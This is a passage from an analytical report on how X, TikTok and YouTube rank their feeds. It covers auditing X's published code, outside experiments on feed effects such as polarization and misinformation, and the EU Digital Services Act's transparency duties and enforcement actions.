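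Publishing the prompts would help, because an auditor could read what X had told Grok to look for. But a language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt. In the 2025 system, Grok labels each post once and the feed reuses the stored label. Suppose Grok would label a certain joke as spam in 30 runs out of 100, and the stored label was spam. An auditor who later ran the same prompt once would have a 70 per cent chance of not getting the spam label, and might conclude that the filter had not flagged the joke. So auditors need the stored labels as well as the prompts, and enough repeated runs to see how much the labels vary.

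Bekavac and Mayer also ask for two things that would take X little effort. One is a list of the programs in use, so that nobody mistakes leftover code for rules that still apply. The other is a public version of the code that changes whenever the live system does, so that auditors can date what they find.

### Is this the code that runs?

Everything so far assumes that X runs the code it publishes. When Slashdot's readers discussed the August release, several pointed out that outsiders can't check this. One expected the general code to be accurate, but not the "levers" that X can pull on a live system. This distinction is sensible, because X could change a setting in seconds after publication without altering the public code. Inventing a hundred thousand lines of plausible code would be a lot of work, and former employees could expose it.

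Musk seemed to accept the point in July 2026. He promised in a post to publish all of X's code "with no exceptions" after a security review, and to let third-party reviewers examine the running system and confirm that it matched the published code (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*). Ten days later he said this would happen in August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted that X had not named any auditors or explained how an audit would work (*马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”*, 2026, "Musk pushes X to go fully open source").

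The August release fell short of the promise, though it contained more than most critics had predicted. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes X's announcement, which offered the code that affects visibility in the For You timeline and a tool for seeing the labels on one's own account. This is much less than the whole of X, and neither item is a third-party check. It is unclear whether any reviewer has examined the live system since. Musk's record gives reason for doubt, since X rarely updated the code it released in 2023.

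A proper check would have to cover the program, the settings and the trained model, since a change to any of them can change the feed. To check the program, reviewers could compile the published code and compare the result with what is on X's servers. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, makes this comparison easy because changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different string.

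X could also publish an hourly hash of the live settings and model that it wants to keep secret, without revealing their content. A reviewer who later received the files in confidence could recompute the hashes and confirm that X had not altered the files in the meantime. The hashes would not prove that the servers had used those files. To check that, the reviewer would need to pick real requests at random, rerun them from the recorded inputs and compare the results with the feeds that people received.

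If a reviewer reran 1,000 requests and all of them matched the published system, the reviewer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of requests differ from it. The sample would have only about one chance in 23,000 of missing a secret rule that affected one request in 100, such as a boost for a very prominent account. It would miss a rule that affected one request in 10,000 about nine times in ten. A check that caught any large manipulation could therefore miss a targeted restriction on a few obscure users, unless the reviewer also sampled the requests in which those users' posts were candidates.

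All of this requires X to keep complete records, including the random assignment of people to experiment groups, and to let someone see them. Without that access, outsiders can only test whether the feed behaves as the published code predicts. A match would be weaker evidence than a mismatch, because many different systems can produce similar feeds.

### Gaming and trade secrets

The usual reason for not publishing more is that people would exploit it. The Knight First Amendment Institute raised this risk about the 2023 release, and Bekavac and Mayer accept that full disclosure of moderation rules and thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them. The risk depends on what X discloses.

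Knowing the weights gives a manipulator limited help. To benefit from the high weight on copied links, an author still has to write posts whose links the model predicts people will copy. Creators can beg readers to copy the link, but people begged for likes and replies long before X published any weights. Secrecy also hinders ordinary users more than spammers, because a spammer with 500 accounts can learn a lot about a secret rule by trial and error and a user with one account can't.

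The trained model is more dangerous to release. A spammer who had it could score thousands of versions of a message and post only the highest-scoring one, and X could not detect the testing. Releasing the classifiers behind the filters carries the same risk. If a classifier removed posts with a spam score above 0.8, a person who could run it could keep rewriting a message until it scored 0.79.

The cutoff alone is much less useful to that person, because someone who knows that the limit is 0.8 but can't calculate a message's score has learned almost nothing about how to get past the filter. An auditor could learn more from it if X also published the classifier's error rates. A lower cutoff catches more spam but also removes more innocent posts, so the auditor could see how many innocent posts X was willing to remove when it chose 0.8 over 0.9. Since X keeps the classifiers secret anyway,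 it has little apparent reason to hide the cutoffs too, unless it fears that spammers could combine them with labels they see on their own accounts.

Trade secrecy is the other common objection, and it also applies to some parts of the system more than others. Platforms treat their ranking logic, weights and experiments as confidential. X has now published much of the logic and the weights, which suggests that it doesn't see them as the source of its advantage. As one Slashdot reader argued, a social platform's value lies in its users, whom a rival would not gain by copying the code. Secrecy is easier to defend for a trained model, because it is expensive to produce, a competitor could use it directly, and it may retain traces of what individual users did.

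X's release doesn't explain its omissions, so outsiders can't judge whether X has a good reason for each one. Bekavac and Mayer therefore treat their list of dead ends as requests that researchers could make under a legal right of access. A vetted researcher could examine the evergreen list or measure the effect of the checkmark without X having to publish either.

Neither objection is a strong reason for X to withhold how it judges its experiments. If X disclosed that it had chosen its reply weight to bring more people back within a week, spammers could not use that information. Rivals would learn a little, but every large platform already tests for return visits. A page of such test results would reveal more about X's goals than the 615,000 lines of the older repository.

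## Testing the feed from outside

Outsiders can't see X's own test results, but they can run their own tests without the code or the weights. They compare what a feed shows under different conditions, or what happens to the people who read it. The table lists the five main methods. Two causes are confounded when they change together, so that a test can't separate their effects.

| Method | What researchers vary | What they hold fixed | What stays confounded |
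|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | What each account watches | The account's age, location and other behaviour | The system's rules and the supply of posts |
| Donated user data | Nothing; they compare what the platform has already shown | The person, if they compare two feeds of one user | Every difference between the two feeds |
| Counterfactual bots | Who picks the next video, a real person or a fixed rule | The viewing history up to that point | How the person would have reacted to the other videos |
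| Browser tools that reorder a live feed | The position of chosen posts | The platform's own selection | Which feature of those posts matters |
| Random assignment to a ranked or chronological feed | The feed setting | The mix of people in each group | Which part of the ranking system matters |

### Accounts that imitate people

An automated account has only the history its makers give it. If two such accounts watch different videos and then receive different recommendations, the videos they watched are the likely reason.

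In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used this method to look for a political slant. Each week they opened 21 new TikTok accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day playing up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days playing whatever the For You page showed. Over 27 weeks, 323 successful runs produced about 284,000 recommendations.

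Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more videos that agreed with their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more videos from the opposing side, mostly attacks. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2 per cent, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at 5.8 per cent. Language models judged the politics of each video from its transcript. Transcripts were available for only 23 per cent of the unique videos.

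A slant like this could arise without any political rule. If Republicans made more attack videos than Democrats, or better ones, a system designed only to maximize views would show more of them to everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this explanation with 48 models of a recommender that uses only visible figures, such as likes, comments and follower counts. The models predicted a much smaller slant than the one in the accounts' feeds. But TikTok also has data that outsiders can't see, such as how long each person watches, and they conclude that they can't determine the mechanism.

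Automated accounts also leave out the choices of real viewers. If a person's recommendations become more extreme, the recommender may be causing the change or responding to what the person chooses to watch. *Counterfactual bots* help separate the two. The bots all start with the same real person's viewing history. One then watches what the person watched next, while the others choose from the recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference between the first bot's results and the others' gives an estimate of how much the person's own choices contributed. The test of TikTok's "Not interested" button with copied accounts used a similar idea.

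*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes bots that used more than 150 Google accounts to replay viewing histories recorded by the media company Nielsen. The bots played each video for half as long as the real person had. According to Ghasemian and colleagues' summary, YouTube's recommender steered people with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. YouTube may have intended this, but a system that drifts towards popular videos would have the same effect, because few extreme videos are among the most popular.

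Researchers still dispute whether YouTube leans to one side. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reports on 360 bots, 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right. All posed as men aged 30 to 40, so age and sex don't affect the comparison, but women or older viewers might get different recommendations.

### Two feeds for the same person

Some real users, whose long histories no bot can fully imitate, let researchers copy what a platform shows them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected tweets from 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they took the top ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

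The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets alone. They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about the opposing party, by 0.17.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (by 0.06) but the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18). So for political tweets, the feed did not give people more of what they said they wanted, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

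The ratings are some evidence about what Twitter was optimising, but they don't identify the objective. If its predictions were poor, a system designed to show people what they want could produce the same ratings as one designed without that goal.

Milli and colleagues also tried a different objective. From each person's roughly twenty tweets, they kept the ten the person most wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The small pool limits what this can show, since Twitter's ranking chose half of the tweets and may have included few civil ones from opponents.

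The comparison with a chronological feed has a weakness too. Twitter's ranking had already influenced whom people followed, so some of its effects were present in both sets of tweets. The ranked feed also included posts by strangers, which the chronological one did not.

### The study behind the "ragebait" headlines

The study by Epstein and colleagues did not measure anger. In August 2026 several outlets, including two covering the study, reported that X favours posts that make people angry. 404 Media wrote that X's algorithm "learns what you hate and shows you more of it", and Engadget made a similar claim in the headline of an article by Bonk (2026), *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats*.

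The study used the feeds of 715 American X users from September and October 2024. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts, using the same list of 19 values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used for their feed controls. The researchers looked only at posts from accounts each person followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. They then compared these estimates with each person's ranking of the 19 values.

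People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted correlated negatively with the person's own, at −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a second study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

The ranking demoted posts about caring, and obeying rules, a secure society and tradition were among the values it promoted most strongly. A post praising tradition may irritate readers who rank tradition low, but that alone doesn't make it ragebait. Milli and colleagues' earlier study provides better evidence on anger.

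Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to matched much less well, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. If Democrats often reply to posts they object to, and the system treats replies as a strong sign of interest, it will show them more such posts.

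The figures for likes and reposts do not support the broad claim in Stanford HAI's account that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The evidence on replies is also limited. Replies made up 6.8 per cent of reactions, and the study analysed 961 reactions from 149 people. If the same share applies to that sample, it contained about 65 replies.

Epstein told 404 Media that the party difference might instead arise because X has more right-wing posts overall. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it calls for a causal test. Nikita Bier, a former manager at X, later said that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait. His statement supports the study's account but doesn't come from the feeds collected for the study.

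### Moving posts in a live feed

Researchers can better identify causes by changing the feed themselves. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), a browser extension reordered each participant's For You feed on X before it appeared on the screen. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* points out that this required no cooperation from the platform.

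The extension moved posts that a language model had classified as hostile. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The study ran for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, 727 people had either an unchanged feed or one with hostile posts pushed far down. In the other, 529 people had either an unchanged feed or one with extra hostile posts inserted at random positions. The table shows the differences from the unchanged feeds, all on scales from 0 to 100.

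| Measure | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth in size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise, and the true change after the study for people who saw fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the final survey.

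In one experiment, moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91 per cent, while in the other, adding such posts raised exposure by only 23 per cent. Warmth changed by about the same amount in both, so the results don't give a fixed effect per post. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the added posts from other participants' feeds. These may have differed from the posts X would have chosen.

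Random assignment shows that the reordering caused the differences. But the researchers designed the reordering, so the experiment shows what hostile posts do to people rather than what X's ranking does. The simplest explanation of why X promotes hostile posts also requires that they draw more reactions than other political posts, and the experiment found no sign that they did.

It is not certain that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing activity. No change in reposting was statistically significant, but the rate fell from 0.74 to 0.46 per cent when the extension moved hostile posts down, and rose from 0.52 to 1.07 per cent when it added them. A larger study might have found a real difference, although Piccardi and colleagues expect it would be small.

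*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments that gave researchers even more control. Participants watched up to five YouTube videos, choosing each one after the first from four options. One version offered three videos from the same political side as the last video and one from the other side, while another offered two from each. Only the mix of options differed, so its effect is easy to isolate, but experiments that last one sitting provide little evidence about the effects of years of use.

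### Turning the ranking on and off

Researchers can measure the effect of a platform's own ranking by randomly assigning people to a ranked or a chronological feed. A group of academics did this with Meta during the 2020 US election. Facebook and Instagram users who were moved to a chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Li and Gao mention a related study in which showing Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources also made no measurable difference to their attitudes.

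*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat the 2020 result as evidence that feed ranking is harmless. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the For You feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

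Among people who had used the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed became more active and more conservative on current issues. A combined measure of their political views moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalty and feelings about the other party did not change measurably.

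Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following accounts they discovered through the ranked feed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

Suppose the ranking leads someone to follow five activists, whose posts move that person's opinion from 50 to 53 on a 100-point scale. If the person then switches to a chronological feed, they still follow the five accounts and their opinion stays at 53. An experiment that only turned the ranking off would find no effect, although the ranking had moved the person's opinion by three points.

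However, the people who had used the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and more likely to be college graduates. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but they may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they read.

The study also compared about 268,000 posts from each type of feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one, while the liberal share rose much less, from 32.0 to 33.0 per cent. The largest political difference was in the sources of posts. News organisations supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

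Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on feelings about the other party, but this is compatible with Piccardi and colleagues' result. Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that both contained hostile posts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension removed most of them. Hostile posts can affect people even if X's ranking as a whole doesn't change how many of them people see enough to show up in a survey.

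### Rebuilding X's 2023 ranking

None of these experiments could change a single weight inside X. Li and Gao did so in their simulation, which combined the published 2023 design with a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election. After scoring the posts, the simulation gives each one a number of views in proportion to its score:

views = 100.9 × score / median score

The simulation then generates reactions according to how many people see the post and how likely each reaction is. With the 2023 weights, posts linking to unreliable websites received 22.1 per cent of the views of posts with a reliability rating. On X, they received 20.6 per cent, so the simulation reproduced the overall split quite well.

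Posts linking to unreliable sites reached fewer people than posts linking to mainstream news, although the paper sets out to explain why misinformation spreads faster. On X, they had about a third as many views on average. The simulation can measure how much better or worse posts linking to unreliable sites do, relative to mainstream posts, when the rule changes. The table shows this for 2,500 posts of each kind. A positive number means that the unreliable sites gained.

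| Change to the 2023 rule | Effect on the difference in views per post |
|---|---|
| Gate that requires enough predicted replies and quotes | −37.8 |
| Halve the reply weight | +1.5 |
| Use the 2026 weights | +0.8 |

The 2026 weights therefore made almost no difference. The change of 0.8 views is small beside the 101 views of a typical post, and its standard error of 0.71 makes it compatible with no change. Halving only the reply weight helped the unreliable sites slightly, because their posts draw fewer replies. In the 2026 weights, replies count for even less, but quotes count for more (5, up from an assumed 2), which favours mainstream posts. These two changes probably partly cancelled out.

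Li and Gao needed both the code and the election posts to get this answer. The code contains the formula, and the posts show which sources attract replies. With both, they could change one component of the formula, keep everything else the same, including the posts, and estimate how views would have differed under other weights.

The result applies only to a simplified version of X. The small ranking model uses 18 facts about the post, its author and the time of day, and nothing about the reader, so it can't show what the weights do to one person's feed. The simulation also doesn't retrain the model or let people change what they post.

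"Misinformation" here means a link to a website with a poor record, whether or not the claim is false. Li and Gao checked this with 851 posts that had a Community Note, a correction written by X's users. Of these posts, 805 had been rated misleading. The gate would have moved posts with notes down slightly less than similar posts without them. It works against a pattern of reactions that is common for unreliable sites, but it does not detect whether a claim is false.

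Epstein and colleagues' account suggests that people would see fewer posts that clash with their values if the feed gave replies less weight. But in the simulation, lowering that weight gives unreliable sites a small advantage. Both could be true, and a platform trying to avoid both harms would then have to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

### From an effect to its cause

The For You feed differs from a chronological feed in several ways at once. For example, it adds posts by strangers and orders posts by predicted reactions. Suppose angry posts make up 10 per cent of the chronological feed and 18 per cent of the ranked one. The table gives two invented explanations that fit these figures equally well.

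| Feed | Share of angry posts if strangers' posts are the main cause | Share if the ordering is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 10% | 10% |
| Chronological, with strangers' posts added | 17% | 11% |
| Accounts the person follows, ordered by predicted reactions | 11% | 17% |
| Full For You feed | 18% | 18% |

X offers users only the feeds in the top and bottom rows, so outsiders can't tell which column is right. Five components that X could switch on or off independently would give 32 possible feeds. Researchers can sometimes narrow the choice. For instance, Epstein and colleagues looked only at posts from followed accounts, so strangers' posts can't have produced the mismatch they found.

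Published code can help researchers design a more specific test. For example, X's boost for mutual follows covers friends' original posts but not their replies. Researchers who had collected feeds before and after the boost took effect could check whether friends' original posts became more prominent while the same friends' replies did not. If so, the boost would be the likely cause. If both became more prominent, that would point to another cause.

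That test would work only if X made no other change at the same time that treats original posts and replies differently. At the rate Elon Musk gave in 2023, one change every 24 to 48 hours, the live algorithm would have changed between 25 and 50 times during Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison, because both groups were studied over the same weeks, but the result is an average over many versions of the ranking and may not describe the version people use now.

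Experiments on individuals also miss the effects ranking has on everyone. A person who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the ranked one. If ranking has led politicians to attack each other more, their attacks appear in both feeds, and the experiment doesn't measure that effect. Milli and colleagues note this limitation of the 2020 Meta study, and it also applies to their own comparison.

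Restricted access makes outside tests harder. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, so they relied on most participants' own reports of which feed they had used. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. Piccardi and colleagues' extension worked only in a desktop browser, so participants had to avoid the phone app. A platform can provide far better data, but then researchers depend on a company with a stake in the result. EU law gives some researchers a right to request data, which could reduce that dependence.

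Even a test that identified the responsible component would not show what the company intended. X's ranking model might give conservative posts higher scores because the company's owner wanted that, or because the model had learned that such posts draw more reactions. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. A slant can therefore arise without him, though the slant in 2023 may have had a different origin. Ghasemian and colleagues measure how YouTube's recommendations behave but decline to judge their overall quality, because YouTube's objectives are "not observable to us".

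### When the effect is enough

People often act on an effect before they understand its cause. In 1854 a London parish removed the handle of a water pump after the doctor John Snow linked the pump to cases of cholera, about thirty years before Robert Koch identified the bacterium responsible. The parish only needed to know that people who drank the water fell ill, not why they did or whether anyone had meant to poison them.

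The same reasoning applies to some decisions about feeds. If a ranked feed makes users angrier than a chronological one, a regulator can ask the platform to reduce the difference. The platform can work out which component to change, because it has the code, the data and the ability to switch components on and off. Outsiders can then repeat the test. Someone choosing between X's two tabs can also use the average effect without knowing how the formula works.

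A platform can meet a target for one effect in unwelcome ways. When Milli and colleagues selected tweets that users wanted, the selection was less hostile partly because fewer tweets came from political opponents. A regulator that measured only hostility would have counted this as a success. It would also need to track the variety of views, and perhaps how often the platform mistakenly demotes harmless political posts.

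An effect alone does not show whether a company deceived its users or deliberately helped a party. Those accusations concern what people at the company knew and wanted, and the same feed could come from a deliberate choice, a careless one or a tendency nobody had noticed. An effect also does not show which repair will work. Someone who knew only that unreliable sites did too well on X might have tried new weights, but in Li and Gao's simulation most new weights made the problem worse.

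## What the law requires platforms to explain

Platforms have the records that would settle most arguments about their feeds, and in the European Union the Digital Services Act (DSA) can require them to share some of those records. The DSA has applied in full since February 2024. Some of its duties cover nearly all online platforms, and stricter ones cover "very large" platforms, which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and include X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

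Five articles matter most for feeds. The table's last column matches them to the four questions people may ask about a feed: what put a post there, what the system rewards, why its designers chose that, and whether the choice is defensible.

| Article | Duty | Who gets the information | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of the recommender system and the reasons for their relative importance | Everyone | What the system rewards, and perhaps why |
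| 38 | Offer an option that does not use profiling (very large platforms) | Users | None directly, but users can compare two feeds |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the recommender's design (very large platforms) | The European Commission and auditors; the public gets an edited report | Whether the design is defensible |
| 40 | Explain algorithms to regulators, and give data to vetted researchers (very large platforms) | Regulators and researchers | Any of the four, depending on the request |

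None of these articles entitles a person to know why a particular post appeared in their feed. Article 26 of the DSA does give that right for advertisements, by requiring platforms to let people find out, directly from an advertisement, the main parameters that determined who would see it. This may be one reason Guo and Wei found cues beside advertisements four times as often as beside ordinary posts. People who post also have a right to a statement of reasons if a platform demotes their post for breaking its rules, but not if the post simply gets a low score.

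Article 38 lets people see roughly what profiling does to their feed by comparing it with a feed that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. X's chronological tab doesn't use profiling, and in 2023 TikTok offered EU users a feed of videos that were popular near them and around the world. The comparison is crude because the two feeds differ in several ways at once.

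The option of a feed without profiling also works only if the user's choice lasts. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, in interim proceedings, ordered Meta to stop returning Facebook and Instagram users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, takes a similar view in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form in September 2026. The board says platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people towards profiling. While someone uses the feed without profiling, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them.

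Article 40 comes closest to revealing a company's objectives, because it lets regulators demand an explanation of how a platform tests its algorithms as well as how they work. If X chose its reply weight by experiment, the Commission can ask what the experiment measured. The Commission has similar powers during an investigation. In January 2025 it asked X for internal documents on its recommender system and ordered the company to preserve documents on later changes.

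Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to minors. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the DSA neither mentions nor excludes source code here. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, list A/B test results as an example of data that researchers may request. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets. A researcher who only wanted to know why X gives replies a weight of 5 would also have to connect the question to a systemic risk.

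*Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that this "vertical" transparency, meaning disclosure to oversight bodies, is essential for understanding risks that no single user can see. But its value depends on how well those bodies work, and users mostly have to trust the results.

### What counts as a main parameter

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, is the only one of these duties that requires an explanation for everybody. A platform's terms and conditions must set out, in "plain and intelligible language", the main parameters of its recommender system and any options for changing them. They must include at least the criteria that are "most significant in determining the information suggested" and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters".

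The law firm Freshfields reads this as not requiring platforms to explain every parameter, and its examples are watch history, time spent and location, which are all inputs to the model. But "parameter" could also mean a prediction, a weight or a whole stage of the system, and which one is most significant depends on how a lawyer measures significance. For X's August system and the earlier posts A and B, the possibilities include the following.

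| Measure of significance | Main parameter |
|---|---|
| Largest weight, ignoring its sign | Reports (−234) |
| Largest positive weight | Copied links (20) |
| Largest term in post A's score | Likes |
| What put post B above post A | Replies |
| What excludes the most posts | The search for candidates |

The last row follows from arithmetic. Suppose that 100 million recent posts could appear in a feed and the system fetches 3,000 of them, or about one in 33,000. The remaining stages keep 35 of those 3,000, or about one in 86. A statement that discussed only predicted reactions would leave out the fetching stage, which excluded nearly all the posts.

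The phrase "in determining the information suggested" counts against the first two rows, because a weight has no effect until it is multiplied by a prediction. The phrase gives no reason to prefer any one of the other three. Bekavac and Mayer add another candidate, X's list of "evergreen" posts. They argue that the selection of these posts would plausibly count as a main parameter if the channels that use the list are switched on.

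A platform can also avoid the problem by using broad categories. If X listed "your interactions" as one parameter, that parameter would cover almost all of its sixty or so predictions, and X could truthfully call it the most significant. Broader categories make the statement safer for the company but less informative for readers.

The phrase "reasons for the relative importance" could make the duty much more demanding. The statement "Replies count for ten times as much as likes" gives the relative importance of two predictions. Read literally, the law also requires the platform to say why people at the company chose that weighting, for example "In our tests, more people came back when replies counted for more". Under a looser reading, "because replies are a strong sign of interest" would be enough, though it could describe almost any feed.

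The reason for a weight might also be technical. X's report weight, for example, is large partly because reports are rare, and a full explanation would separate that from how much X cares about reports. Before the duty applied to most platforms, Verfassungsblog (2023) warned that the duty's usefulness would depend on how people interpreted it.

Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that Article 27's wording overlaps with that of a 2019 EU regulation on ranking. The earlier regulation protects businesses that sell through platforms, while Article 27 mainly protects consumers. The 2019 regulation also explicitly requires platforms to disclose whether a business can pay to rank higher, which Article 27 does not. Bekavac and Mayer report an argument by the European consumer organisation BEUC that if a paid subscription boosts a user's posts, the platform may have to label them as advertisements.

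### What platforms tell their users

In 2025, TikTok's help page on recommendations listed three groups of factors: what users do, such as liking or skipping a video; information about the video, such as its sounds and hashtags; and information about the user, such as language and location. TikTok wrote that for most people the first group, which includes time spent watching, generally counts for more than the others. The explanation was in plain language and ranked the groups, but it did not compare the factors within the first group, so a reader could not tell whether watching a video to the end would outweigh tapping "Not interested".

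In 2023, Meta published 22 "system cards" for Facebook and Instagram. Each card describes the stages of a feed, from gathering posts to ranking them, and lists examples of the signals and predictions involved, along with the controls a person can use. The cards list many more factors than TikTok's page, but they don't include the weights, so they don't show which factors matter.

In a 2021 blog post not written for the DSA, YouTube explained its choices better than either company did. YouTube had once ranked videos largely by clicks, but found that people often clicked on videos they did not go on to watch. In 2012 it began to use viewing time, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. It later added surveys, because the time people spent watching was not always well spent. The post gives no weights, but it explains what YouTube measured, why it changed the measure and how the change affected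 views. It is still the company's own account, and says little about revenue.

X has published far more detail than any of them, but publishing its code doesn't by itself satisfy Article 27. The law requires an explanation in plain language in the terms and conditions, and few users can read source code.

A statement could be both short and informative. X might write, with invented test results:

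"The For You feed ranks posts mainly by how likely you are to react to them. Ignoring predicted replies would change 9 of the 35 posts in a typical feed, ignoring likes would change 7, and ignoring complaints would change 2. We chose the weight on replies because, when we tested it, more people came back within a week. Posts from accounts you do not follow lose a quarter of their score. Tapping 'Not interested' reduces similar posts, but your later activity can outweigh it. The Following tab can show posts in chronological order."

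This method measures a prediction's importance by what happens when the system ignores it, which avoids misleading comparisons of weights. But it can understate the importance of predictions that usually rise and fall together, such as likes and reposts. Ignoring either one might change 3 posts, while ignoring both might change 12. X would need to test such groups together as well as separately, say which groups it had used, and repeat the tests when it changed the system.

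### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes three breaches: X's paid blue checkmark misled users and exposed them to scams, its public archive of advertisements was unreliable and not transparent enough, and it failed to give researchers the data access the law requires. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, researchers could no longer get the data independently, and X's procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles.

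Bekavac and Mayer stress that the decision did not concern ranking. X could have corrected all three faults without explaining anything more about its feed. Better access for researchers would still help outsiders test the feed, so the decision may help people learn what the feed does, though not why X built it that way.

The Commission accepted X's proposed remedies on 15 July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) ("EU accepts corrective measures from X after the fine imposed in late 2025"). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support X, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

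### TikTok and the "rabbit hole"

The Commission has examined the design of the feed more closely in its case against TikTok. On 6 February 2026 it published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), which covered infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system. It preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features might harm people and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them.

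On 6 November, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* set out a second set of findings about the feed. They concern the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the system responds to a person's interest in a subject by showing more and more of it. The Commission argues that hundreds of videos in a row about weight loss or loneliness can damage the mental health of vulnerable adults and minors, even if a single one may do no harm.

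EUbusiness' *TikTok's 'rabbit holes' effect could breach EU internet rules* (2026) sets out the reasoning. If someone repeatedly watches videos about body image, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. TikTok's measures to vary the feed do not reduce the repetition enough. The "Not interested" button may not be enough either, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over the person's request to see less. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments partly fit this, since the button worked well at first but its effect often faded once an account went back to watching.

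Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before the Commission decides. The company rejects the November findings as well. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), it called them "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort how the platform works. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of its global annual turnover.

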